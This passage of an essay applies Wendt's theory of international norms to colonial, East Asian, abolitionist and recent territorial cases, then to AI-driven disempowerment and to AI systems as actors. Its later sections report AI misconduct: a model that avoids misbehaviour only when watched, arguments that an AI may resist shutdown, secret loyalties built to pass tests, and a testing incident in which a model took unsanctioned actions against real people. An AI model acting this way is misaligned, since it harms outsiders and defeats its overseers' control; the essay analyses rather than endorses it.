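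Interests and norms supported each other inside the circle. Small groups of settlers ruled large populations and feared that a war among Europeans would encourage revolt. When war broke out in 1914, Kenya's only daily newspaper called for the colonies to stay neutral so that British and German settlers could continue to carry "the white man's burden", but the British government refused. Colonized people benefited very little from the restraint, since it helped their rulers cooperate against them.

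Shared norms can therefore restrain the strong toward some weak actors and permit almost anything toward others. Wendt acknowledges this, noting that Lockean culture became global partly through a Hobbesian process of colonialism and that the requirements for membership changed over time. A state no longer has to be Christian or monarchical, but since the twentieth century others have increasingly expected it to be a nation-state with modern institutions. Strong states set most of these requirements. Outsiders gained admission by meeting them, as Japan did, or by making colonial rule too burdensome to maintain. The colonised peoples also appealed to Europeans' own principles, which gave some of their rulers a moral reason to leave. Historians still disagree about how much the burden of colonial rule and these appeals each mattered.

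### Rank and peace in East Asia

Unlike the standard of civilisation, which excluded weak outsiders, the East Asian tribute system gave them a lower place. David Kang argued in *East Asia Before the West* (2010) that this order was unusually peaceful. He studied relations among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan from the founding of the Ming dynasty in 1368 to the Opium War of 1839–42, and counted only two major wars between them, China's invasion of Vietnam in 1407 and Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592. Kang explained that the smaller states accepted China's superior rank, and China in return left them to run their own affairs. Tribute missions often profited their senders because the emperor reciprocated with presents and trading rights.

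If Kang is right, a powerful state can leave weak neighbours alone for centuries without regarding them as equals. None of Wendt's roles describes such a relationship, because they are all symmetric.

Critics doubt both that there was a peace and that Kang has explained it. The count leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1636–37, which forced Korea to transfer its allegiance to the Manchus before they took Beijing. It also leaves out the constant wars on China's northern and western frontiers. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty destroyed the Zunghar state in Central Asia and killed much of its population. Kang answers that the nomads did not share the Confucian culture that linked the four states, so the contrast supports him. But his answer makes the protection depend on cultural similarity, much as it did in Europe.

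Yuan-kang Wang's *Harmony and War* (2011) offers a realist alternative. He concluded from Song and Ming dynasty records that Chinese leaders tended to attack when they were strong and became defensive when they were weak, regardless of Confucian teaching. The historian Peter Perdue questioned whether there was a tribute "system" at all, since officials used tribute ceremonies for very different purposes.

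Vietnam's history fits both sides of this dispute. The Ming annexed the country after the invasion of 1407, and a Vietnamese rebellion took about ten years to drive them out. Vietnam's new ruler then sent tribute, and the Ming did not try to annex the country again. He had accepted a lower rank, as Kang would expect, but only after his soldiers had shown that Vietnam was hard to rule. Korea is better evidence for Kang because the Ming never tried to conquer it, although it was close and much weaker. But Korea guarded an approach to China, so a friendly Korean court was useful to the Ming.

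### Britain and the slave trade

Few strong states have given up as much for people who could not repay them as Britain did in its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. The campaign began with Britain's ban on its own trade in 1807 and lasted until the Atlantic trade ended around 1867. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that more than 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost an average of nearly 2 percent of national income a year. Britain had been the leading slave-trading nation, and the sugar that enslaved people produced in its West Indian colonies was worth about 4 percent of national income in 1805–06. The campaign also caused disputes with France, Spain, Portugal, Brazil and the United States, whose ships the Royal Navy wanted to search.

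Kaufmann and Pape concluded from the size of Britain's losses that it had not acted for material reasons. They also doubted that a transnational moral community was responsible. The committed abolitionists were mostly Protestant Dissenters and Evangelicals who wanted to rid their own country of sin. They could get their way because Parliament was closely divided and governments needed their votes. Politicians who cared little about slavery supported the campaign in exchange for help with other things, an arrangement Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll".

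This supports Wendt's claim that moral beliefs can lead a powerful state to make large sacrifices for people it does not need. It counts against his claim that states learn who they are mainly from how other states treat them, because the important beliefs here came from British churches. The enslaved had only a little influence over how Britain saw itself. Olaudah Equiano's account of his enslavement sold widely in Britain, and revolts in Haiti and Jamaica made slavery look dangerous as well as wrong.

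The restraint was also narrower and less secure than the totals suggest. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the duties that had kept slave-grown sugar out of the British market, which helped planters in Cuba and Brazil. In 1850 the House of Commons came close enough to recalling the anti-slavery squadron from West Africa that the prime minister, Lord John Russell, threatened to resign over it. Meanwhile, Britain was conquering much of India. It also bombarded Lagos in 1851 and annexed it ten years later, partly justifying its actions as a way to suppress the slave trade.

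### Grading relationships

Counting wars and conquests misses most of what Wendt means by friendship, because two states can avoid war for decades while still preparing to fight each other. *The Puzzle of Peace* (2016), by Gary Goertz, Paul Diehl and Alexandru Balas, tries to measure the difference by grading relationships between pairs of states from 1900 to 2006 on a five-step scale.

| Grade | Relationship | Nearest role in Wendt's scheme |
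|---|---|---|
| 0 | Severe rivalry | Enemy or rival |
| 0.25 | Lesser rivalry | Rival |
| 0.5 | Negative peace: no fighting, but little cooperation | None exactly |
| 0.75 | Warm peace | Close to friend |
| 1 | Security community | Friend, if the states also help each other |

They found that relationships between states became much more peaceful after 1945, as many severe rivalries ended and more pairs reached the upper grades. They attributed much of this to norms about territory and better ways of managing disputes.

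The scale is useful because it can show a relationship getting worse long before a war. It uses evidence such as hostile acts, diplomatic ties, agreements and plans for war. But it grades what states do and say, while Wendt's roles depend on what states believe. A severe rivalry may be a struggle for survival or a series of wars over a province, and a warm peace may rest on any of his three motives.

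### Can a culture move backward?

If norms protect weak states, their safety depends on those norms lasting. Wendt is fairly optimistic that they will. He denies that anarchies must progress from enmity to rivalry to friendship, but argues in the 1999 book that once states have internalised one of the more peaceful cultures, there is little chance they will slip back without a large shock from outside. His examples are invasions, such as the barbarian invasion of Rome, and revolutions within member states, such as the French one. He compares states to voters, citing the philosopher Robert Goodin's observation that governments almost never selectively take the vote away from people once they have it. Wendt reasons that people who have internalised a right will fight hard to keep it.

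The history of American voting rights shows why the comparison is weak. Black men in the South gained the vote after the Civil War, and most had lost it by the early twentieth century. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Black Southerners valued the right and many risked their lives for it, but white Southerners controlled the state governments and the federal government had stopped intervening. Wendt's argument explains why people would defend a right they hold, but it gives much less assurance to people who cannot defend their rights and so most need the strong to keep restraining themselves.

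#### Russia and Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the claim as it applies to Lockean culture. Vladimir Putin had denied for years that Ukraine was a real state, and Russian troops advanced on its capital. In September 2022 Russia announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, having already annexed Crimea in 2014. By Wendt's definitions, Russia treated Ukraine as an enemy because it did not accept Ukraine's right to exist as a free agent.

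One violent state does not change the culture of a system, and Wendt expected other states to unite and reverse its conquests. In October 2022, 143 members of the United Nations General Assembly voted to condemn Russia's annexations in Ukraine, 5 voted against and 35 abstained. Many countries imposed sanctions on Russia and sent weapons to Ukraine. But no coalition sent armies to expel Russia, whereas one had expelled Iraq from Kuwait. Fazal points out that Russia is far stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons, and she thought protecting Ukraine's sovereignty was probably not worth a third world war. States may hold the same norm in both cases but enforce it much less against a strong state.

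Ukraine's own resistance did more to save it than any other state's restraint. Fazal found that about half of the states destroyed by force after 1816 were later re-established, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones were. A people that can organise and fight therefore has a better chance of regaining its state than one that can't.

#### Greenland and Canada

Wendt had used the United States and Canada as an example of friendship. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump said he would use "economic force" to join Canada to the United States, and he repeatedly called it the 51st state. At the same press conference he refused to rule out using military force to gain control of Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO ally of the United States. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told him in May that Canada was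 not for sale.

The dispute over Greenland sharpened in January 2026. The White House said that using the military was always an option, and several European countries sent small numbers of soldiers to the island. Trump then threatened tariffs on eight of them. On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he would not use force. Later that day he announced the framework of a deal with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and dropped the tariff threat.

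The United States' refusal to rule out force against Danish territory broke Wendt's rule of non-violence, which covers threats as well as war. It also changed what allies expected of the United States. In December 2025 Denmark's military intelligence service wrote that the United States no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. The following month, Canada's *Globe and Mail* reported that the Canadian military had modelled a response to an American invasion. Officials thought an invasion very unlikely, but states that are confident of each other's friendship do not usually plan for one.

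Canada's case fits Wendt's roles less neatly. Trump proposed to end Canada's independence, as an enemy would, but through economic pressure rather than force. Wendt's roles link a state's aims to the level of violence it may use, so none of them describes a state that would absorb another peacefully. An economically dependent state might find economic pressure to give up its independence almost as dangerous as the threat of war.

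It is hard to say which motive stopped the United States from taking Greenland in January 2026. European governments had discussed retaliation, share prices had fallen sharply the day before the Davos speech, and members of Congress from both parties had objected to taking an ally's land. Some of the objectors plainly thought it would be wrong. Greenland's 57,000 inhabitants overwhelmingly opposed joining the United States, but they could not have kept its army out, so they depended on other people's objections and on those people's ability to harm the American economy.

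#### Was there an outside shock?

A defender of Wendt could say that these events followed shocks that his theory allows for. That is reasonable for Russia, which lost an empire in 1991 and saw its government change profoundly. Its leaders had also probably never internalised Ukraine's sovereignty very deeply. The reply is much less convincing for the United States. Nobody had invaded it, and its constitution had not changed. An election brought in a president with different views, which happens regularly in democracies. If that counts as a large outside shock, the claim that cultures do not move backward rules out very little.

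The friendship between the United States and Denmark became less secure without a shock of the kind Wendt described, which counts against the claim as it applies to particular relationships. It is less clear whether the culture of the whole system has moved backward, since Wendt expects that to happen only after enough important states have changed.

Scholars disagree about how far the change has gone. *Conquest Is Back*, a March 2025 essay excerpted by RealClearWorld (2025), describes the norm against conquest as crumbling and warns that other powers may be more tempted to fight for land if Russia keeps its gains, particularly with international recognition. Goettlich expects states to alter the norm rather than abandon it. He notes that almost all states, including Russia and Iran, still routinely endorse territorial integrity, although many now weigh it against other principles such as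 self-determination. He found one major exception, the United States under Trump, which no longer referred to territorial integrity as a general principle. In February 2025 the United States also voted with Russia against a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity.

Goettlich takes some comfort from the fact that every justification for conquest has limits. Russia could not easily claim to be protecting Russians in Mongolia, where few live, and he thought it would be implausible for the United States to cite Ukraine as a precedent for conquering Greenland. But in January 2026 Trump instead said that the United States had to own Greenland for its security. A strong state can give that reason for taking almost any place it considers important.

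## Rulers, states and firms that no longer need people

Rulers who could safely ignore weak foreigners have still needed people at home. The European governments that conquered colonies relied on their own citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave those citizens some bargaining power even with rulers who cared little about them. Several writers on AI argue that this material dependence could end for AI-empowered actors, meaning states, firms, rulers or groups whose power rests largely on AI systems. Even slaveholders needed their slaves, so if these writers are right, shared norms face a harder test than any in the historical record.

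### Workers and taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they have a larger effect without trying, by working and spending money. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Firms make what ordinary people want because those people have money to spend.

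AI could break this link in several steps. A firm that replaces workers with a cheaper AI system can undercut its competitors, which then have to do the same. Money that used to pay wages goes to whoever owns the systems. Households then have less to spend, and firms have less reason to produce for them. Fewer people train for jobs that AI may soon take, which makes AI even more attractive to employers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and left people the more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be able to do those as well. People might then live comfortably on dividends or public payments but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to afford necessities.

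*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how AI could replace the staff of a large white-collar firm. The firm first hires fewer junior staff, because AI can do their simple tasks. Later it stops hiring them and waits for a recession or a bad quarter to lay off those who remain. As the systems improve, the same thing happens to middle managers, then senior ones, and in a few firms perhaps even the executives. Regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow this down.

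Drago and Laine are mainly concerned about governments. A government that taxes its people's earnings has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts, because productive citizens pay more tax. A rentier state, which lives mostly on income from a resource such as oil, has much less reason to do so. Drago and Laine expect AI to put many governments in this position. They think AI would have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and cannot replace soldiers or officials. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's government revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

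Rentier states vary widely in how they treat their people, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers of oil states decide how much to spend on welfare by judging the threats to their rule, and Oman's sultan took power in 1970, during a rebellion. If they are right, Omanis gained because they could still rebel, rather than because of the sultan's values. AI might take away that ability to rebel.

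Norway is better evidence that norms matter. It was a democracy with a welfare state before it found oil in 1969, and it still is. But its government gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and voters can still remove it. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large resource income, but not that it would survive if its government didn't need its citizens at all.

Drago and Laine attribute modern improvements in people's lives partly to culture, in the form of moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment, and partly to wealth, technology and governments' incentives. They expect AI to increase wealth, remove those incentives and have a "complicated effect" on Enlightenment values. But they also write that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart", which implies that those values would do little to protect people once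 the incentives are gone.

### Soldiers and officials

A government also needs people to carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it cannot antagonise its soldiers and police, or their communities, too much, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both checks, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grew. Civilian officials have a similar power. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) describes officials who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate as quiet protectors of democracy, and warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root them out unless democracies create new legal protections. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, Brooks (2025) argues that a narrow focus on the military obscures the danger from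 newer means of coercion.

Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed many people to go along with it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into a system that would pass every test and act on that loyalty only after the armed forces had deployed it. Officials with exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons development could gather power until they were able to stage a coup. In each case, one person or a very small group might be enough.

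These arguments matter for Wendt's theory because a norm can restrain a ruler who does not hold it. The historian Bret Devereaux (2025) observes in *The American Civil-Military Relationship* that laws restrain armed people only as far as they collectively agree to be restrained. If soldiers think it is wrong to fire on a crowd, a ruler who disagrees still has to worry that they will refuse. In Wendt's terms, the norm is legitimate for the soldiers, but it restrains the ruler only by force. Replacing the soldiers would remove that restraint, even though the norm would be as popular as before.

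This could happen well before a ruler had replaced everyone. Suppose he orders 100 units against protesters, machines always obey, and the order fails if more than 20 units refuse. If *q* is the share of human units that would refuse and *a* is the share of all units that are machines, the order succeeds when *q*(1 − *a*) ≤ 0.2.

| Human units that would refuse | Units the ruler has to automate |
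|---|---|
| 25% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 80% |

The ruler needs to automate only 80 percent of the force, even if every remaining soldier would refuse. The example leaves out people whose refusal would have a disproportionate effect, such as the technicians who keep the machines working.

### How much dependence remains

AI can already do a good deal of paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent did so in 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is a very fast rise, but a client would still need a person for most of the projects.

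A firm may also let AI do most of the work and still need people to direct it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The percentage doesn't show how many engineers the company needs. If each engineer could direct ten times as many changes, it could stay the same while the company employed far fewer engineers.

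Neither figure covers taxes or soldiers, and rulers have planned more than they have done. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) notes that a Russian minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials. The United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

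Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, doubts that such plans would make rulers independent. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge their work. They could delay a warning of a revolt, or make a recognition system fail while a challenger advanced on the capital. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guard. The Kremlin seems to understand their value, since it gave technology workers deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages after many began to leave Russia in 2022.

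Most autocracies will also have to rent advanced AI from abroad. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. Segal adds in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI firms could themselves cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

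Rulers will therefore still need some people, at least for a while. But the Praetorian Guard bargained for itself, not for the people of Rome. A ruler's dependence on a few hundred engineers does little for millions of other citizens unless the engineers take their side. If the ruler depends on a foreign supplier, that supplier may care even less about the citizens.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a broader reason to expect dependence to last. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal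 Technology* (2025), compared AI to electricity and the internet.

The jump on the Remote Labor Index does not refute them, because a hospital could own a system that could do half its office work and still take ten years to reorganise around it. One of Gunitsky's examples also supports them. China's Zero Trust system searched more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The bureaucrats it monitored objected, and in 2019 local governments began rolling it back. The state still needed these officials, so they could resist the technology that might have weakened them.

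However, slow adoption only delays the point at which rulers, states and firms stop needing people, unless something else changes in the meantime. Adoption may also be fastest where it most weakens people's bargaining power. A hospital has to persuade doctors, insurers and regulators, while an autocrat who wants a new drone force may need the agreement of only a small circle.

The timing is also uncertain because AI progress may be interrupted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that this progress continues while people lose power. People who are losing their livelihoods may interrupt it, since they can still vote, strike and riot.

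### Wendt's four causes without dependence

Applying Wendt's causes of collective identity to rulers, firms and the people under them extends his theory, which was about states. It also stretches the idea of anarchy, since people inside a country normally live under a government. But if a ruler controls the courts and the army, no authority stands over both him and his subjects. Locke wrote in the *Two Treatises* that an absolute prince is still in a state of nature with those he rules. The extension seems reasonable for a ruler whom no institution can restrain, but much less so for a firm that has to obey the law.

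Interdependence weakens most obviously, and it becomes one-sided. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people live on public payments funded by AI profits, they lose economic leverage over the government while it gains leverage over them. A ruler who no longer bargains with unions, taxpayers or conscripts also loses much of the repeated cooperation that might have led him to care about them.

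Common fate may survive because AI creates dangers that threaten everyone. In another essay, *We're all going to die?*, Gunitsky (2026) says he has seen almost nobody in his field ask what a threat to the whole species would do to world politics. The exception he names is Nathan Sears, a political scientist who died in 2023. Sears argued that nuclear war, climate catastrophe and AI had created "survival interdependence", in which each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not states recognise it. He thought that treating such threats as national security matters could make them worse, and proposed "existential security" as an alternative. In Wendt's terms, survival interdependence combines interdependence with common fate.

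This gives powerful actors more reason to identify with each other than with people who have no power. The American and Chinese governments each need the other not to cause a catastrophe. Neither needs anything similar from a farmer in Malawi, who would die in it too. If the two governments cooperate to prevent it, they save his life without giving him any more influence over them.

People who share a common fate also have to recognise it, as Tecumseh found when he tried to unite Native Americans. Gunitsky criticises the estimates that AI leaders give for the probability of disaster, often between 10 and 25 percent, because there are no past cases to calculate them from, though he accepts them as statements of personal confidence. But a ruler who wants to dismiss the danger can easily find a lower estimate. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to recognise as a common fate, because the people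 in control of AI benefit at first. They would share everyone else's fate only if they later lost control themselves.

Homogeneity between rulers and their people could shrink. A legislator who depends on the same hospitals and schools as her voters has a good deal in common with them, but she may have less if AI systems advise her, guard her and do most of the work around her. Countries could also become less alike. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China about 15 percent. The leading AI states and firms, however, may become more alike as they copy each other's methods. They might then show restraint toward one another while still disregarding everyone else, much as the colonial empires did.

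A ruler can still restrain himself from harming people he no longer needs. By Wendt's rule, self-restraint and one other cause are enough for a collective identity. That identity could survive the loss of interdependence if rulers and people recognised a common fate, or still saw each other as the same kind of being (homogeneity). Common fate looks more promising, because Wendt considered homogeneity the weakest of the causes.

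But self-restraint works by easing states' fear of exploitation, and an AI-empowered ruler whom nobody can hurt has no such fear. The problem is that he lacks a motive to care about his people, and he does not gain one because they are harmless.

Restraint alone would also do less for these people than it does for small states. If the United States leaves the Bahamas alone, Bahamians can go on earning a living. But people whose labour nobody wants might starve without anyone attacking them if a few owners control their country's land and machines. In Wendt's terms, they need something closer to the mutual aid of friends than to the limited respect of rivals.

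### Norms that people inherit and norms they practise

Norms that grew out of dependence on people may outlast that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive largely because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Even if he was right about how people gained their rights, something else may have sustained those rights since. France and Germany, for example, stopped conscripting soldiers after the Cold War without taking the vote away from young men.

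Rich countries also spend heavily on people who will never work again. Self-interest explains much of this spending, since pensioners vote and most other voters expect to grow old. It explains less well the support for people born with severe cognitive disabilities, who can seldom organise or threaten anyone. Their relatives can vote, which weakens the example, but it still counts against the view that powerful actors look after people only for profit or out of fear.

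In Wendt's theory, such norms can outlast their causes if actors see them as legitimate and keep confirming them in practice. A norm's survival therefore depends partly on whether powerful people still have occasions to act on it after they stop needing the people it protects.

Suppose two countries pay every citizen the same income out of AI profits. In one, the government set the amount by decree ten years ago and has paid it ever since. In the other, citizens vote on the amount every four years. Two governments have lost office over it, and a third paid more than it wanted to because the courts ordered it to. The two populations are equally well off economically, but only the second country's rulers regularly give way to people they no longer need. The first country's generosity is a norm left over from a time when workers had power, and nobody knows what its government would do if the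 money ran short.

Inherited norms may weaken as officials retire. Those who began their careers when voters' taxes funded the state may feel accountable to voters out of habit. Their successors will only have been taught about accountability, unless they too have had to practise it. Wendt's claim that internalisation deepens with time depends on the practice continuing.

People can also keep up a practice after it has lost its meaning. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people still vote, but politicians rely on AI systems to recommend and write laws and to explain existing ones. Such elections would be evidence of a ceremony more than of a norm. When a powerful actor accepts losing something it wanted, that is better evidence that a norm still holds.

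### When AI changes the culture

Norms may be a poor substitute for dependence if AI also changes what people believe. Kulveit and colleagues extend their argument about the economy to culture. Ideas have always depended on people to believe them and pass them on. Some harmful ideas spread anyway, but communities that adopted the worst ones tended to lose out to others, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, select and spread a large share of stories, arguments and images, ideas could spread without doing people any good, or too fast for people to learn how to resist them.

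Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it. These texts became training data for later models, some of which readily imitate the character. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it easily.

In Wendt's account of reflected appraisals, actors come to see themselves as others treat them. Extending this idea from states to individuals suggests a further danger. If AI companions, tutors and advisers become the "others" that many people deal with most, whoever controls those systems gains some control over what people think they deserve. If people learned to believe that they deserved no better, a ruler might face no struggle for recognition.

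AI can also help people challenge the powerful. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, agrees that AI has become a crucial tool of repression, but argues that it also helps citizens organise and makes corruption much harder for autocrats to hide. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. These are good reasons not to assume culture will change only in rulers' favour. Even so, exposing a corrupt minister achieves little unless somebody can still vote him out, prosecute him or refuse his orders.

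### Keeping leverage or strengthening norms

Most proposals try to preserve people's leverage or divide control of AI, while a few try to strengthen norms directly.

| Proposal | Who makes it | How it would restrain the powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Give ordinary people AI that serves them and makes them more productive | Drago and Laine | They would still need people, or at least have to bargain with them |
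| Share the most advanced systems among several parties and buy critical ones from independent suppliers | Davidson and colleagues | No small group would control everything |
| Tax AI revenue and use it to subsidise human participation in key sectors | Kulveit and colleagues | People would keep some income and some of their roles |
| Protect officials who refuse or expose abuses | Nagawa | Subordinates could still say no |
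| Promote cultural norms that favour human influence over unaccountable AI | Kulveit and colleagues | Powerful actors would think it wrong to bypass people, or expect others to object |

Some of these proposals would preserve real dependence, and others would create it by law. A firm needs skilled workers if it makes more money with them than without them. But if a general needs a human officer's signature only because a regulation requires it, that need lasts only as long as the general respects the regulation. Such legal requirements are themselves norms, and they are only as strong as people's willingness to keep and enforce them.

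It is difficult to get armed forces, for example, to accept such rules. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) notes that officers and soldiers today can use independent judgement in narrow circumstances, so a single illegal order is not enough to make the whole force obey. He proposes replacing this check with safeguards borrowed from the control of nuclear weapons. Codes could verify that an order is genuine, and limits on each commander's reach could contain the damage from a hack. Commanders have good reason to accept both, because both protect their own control. But they often resist rules that would require a second party's consent or let subordinates refuse illegal orders, which are the rules that would stop a commander from staging a coup.

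A different drawback of spreading AI widely is that people who can use it to defend their interests may also be able to use it to build weapons. Drago and Laine therefore want to harden the world against AI catastrophes as well as spread the technology. They argue that hardening it would also remove a common excuse for central control of AI.

Kulveit and colleagues expect norms and rules that limit AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value firms must sacrifice to obey such limits, the more they will gain by getting around them, and countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that do not. A constructivist can reply that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what people want. A company that would never consider slave labour does not count the lost profit as a cost. But whatever a firm wants, it can still lose to a less scrupulous rival, so this reply does not answer the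 argument from competition.

The competitive argument is stronger for firms than for states, because firms often go bankrupt, while recognised states have seldom died since 1945. In a Lockean culture, a country that gave up some growth to keep its people in charge would be poorer and less influential than its neighbours, but it would probably survive. In a Hobbesian culture, the same country might not survive falling behind, so its government would have good reason to automate as fast as its enemies. How far a country can safely protect its people's influence therefore depends partly on how states treat one another.

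It also depends on when the country acts. Governments and firms still need most of the people who would benefit from these safeguards, so voters, workers, soldiers and engineers can demand the safeguards now in return for their cooperation. A ruler who accepts a second key on his drone force while he still needs pilots may do so only out of self-interest. He and his successors would then have to keep using the second key after the pilots had gone.

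## AI systems as parties: can they take in a norm?

Requiring two keys to use a drone force can stop a commander who gives a bad order, but it may not stop an AI system that finds a way to act without them. If AI systems come to act on their own account, people will depend on the self-restraint of the systems as well as that of their owners. Applying Wendt's theory to AI systems extends it further than applying it to rulers or firms, because rulers are people and firms are made up of people.

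### Needs that an AI system may not have

Wendt lists five human needs: security, stable expectations, company, self-esteem and growth. An AI system does not inherit these needs, so anything like them would have to come from another source.

An AI system could have something like a need for security because it has a goal, even if it feels no fear. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that a system whose goals differ from its owner's has strong reason to resist shutdown or reprogramming, because either would keep it from reaching those goals. A predictable world and more computing power also help with most goals, so the system could want stable expectations and growth for the same reason. What would count as its survival is less clear, since many copies of one system can run at once and closing one leaves the others running. Salib discussed the problem of telling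 one AI from another in an interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025).

Having a goal does not so easily make an AI system need company or esteem. Language models learn from human writing and can produce sentences that express loneliness or pride, but they might do so without needing company or esteem.

If an AI system needs security but lacks the social needs, it could learn enmity from people through reflected appraisals, but not friendship. A system with a goal and some ability to resist could become an enemy, as Alter does when Ego treats it as an object. In the friendly sequence, Alter comes to see itself as a friend because Ego takes it for one, which seems to require that Alter care what Ego thinks. Wendt also thinks that selfish cooperation can slowly weaken selfish identities, but nobody knows whether this would happen in an actor with no social needs.

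Wendt's actors also change a little with every encounter. In most current AI systems, the numerical weights that govern behaviour stay fixed during use. A system may carry notes from one session to the next, but the way people treat it doesn't change its weights unless its developer later trains it on records of those sessions.

### Training as a direct route

Developers can shape an AI system's dispositions directly, which no state could do to another. The Allied occupations of Germany and Japan after 1945 were perhaps the nearest equivalent, but they took years and depended on changing the minds of millions of people who could refuse. A developer can give a system a huge number of tasks, score what it does, and adjust its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This resembles the rewards and punishments in Wendt's model, except that the developer controls every encounter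 and can alter the system from within. A system trained this way might follow a norm reliably without caring about anyone's opinion.

Training selects for behaviour, however, and different dispositions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a developer penalises a system whenever it deletes a user's files without permission. The system may learn never to do this, or it may learn to avoid it only when somebody could find out. If the developer catches every such deletion during training, neither disposition leads to a penalty. The two lead to different behaviour later, when the system could gain from a deletion that nobody will notice.

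Wendt's three degrees of internalization can help classify why an AI system follows a norm. A system that holds back because a monitor would block it complies at the first degree, and one that holds back because this serves its other goals complies at the second. Evidence for the third degree, accepting the norm as legitimate, has to come from cases where nothing enforces the norm and breaking it would help the system. One can look for such evidence without deciding whether the system literally believes the norm is legitimate.

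### When nothing enforces the norm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across such a case by accident. In July 2026 it was testing several models' hacking abilities under what its *Incident Report* describes as deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and acted against real people unconnected with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against such conduct. In effect, the testers had relied on the models having already internalised the norm.

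That October, AISI published an investigation of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the situation in a simulation with no connection to the outside world. The researchers compared what seven models did when they continued the task with what the same models said when asked about it. Six of the seven often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, they said that doing so would harm real people. As the researchers gave Mythos 5 more evidence that its target was a real person, its answers became more accurate, but its behaviour hardly changed.

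These models could state the norm, so their behavior was not due to ignorance of it. A model's answers to ethical questions are therefore poor evidence of how deeply it has taken in a norm, much as Hurd found that leaders' explanations are poor evidence about states.

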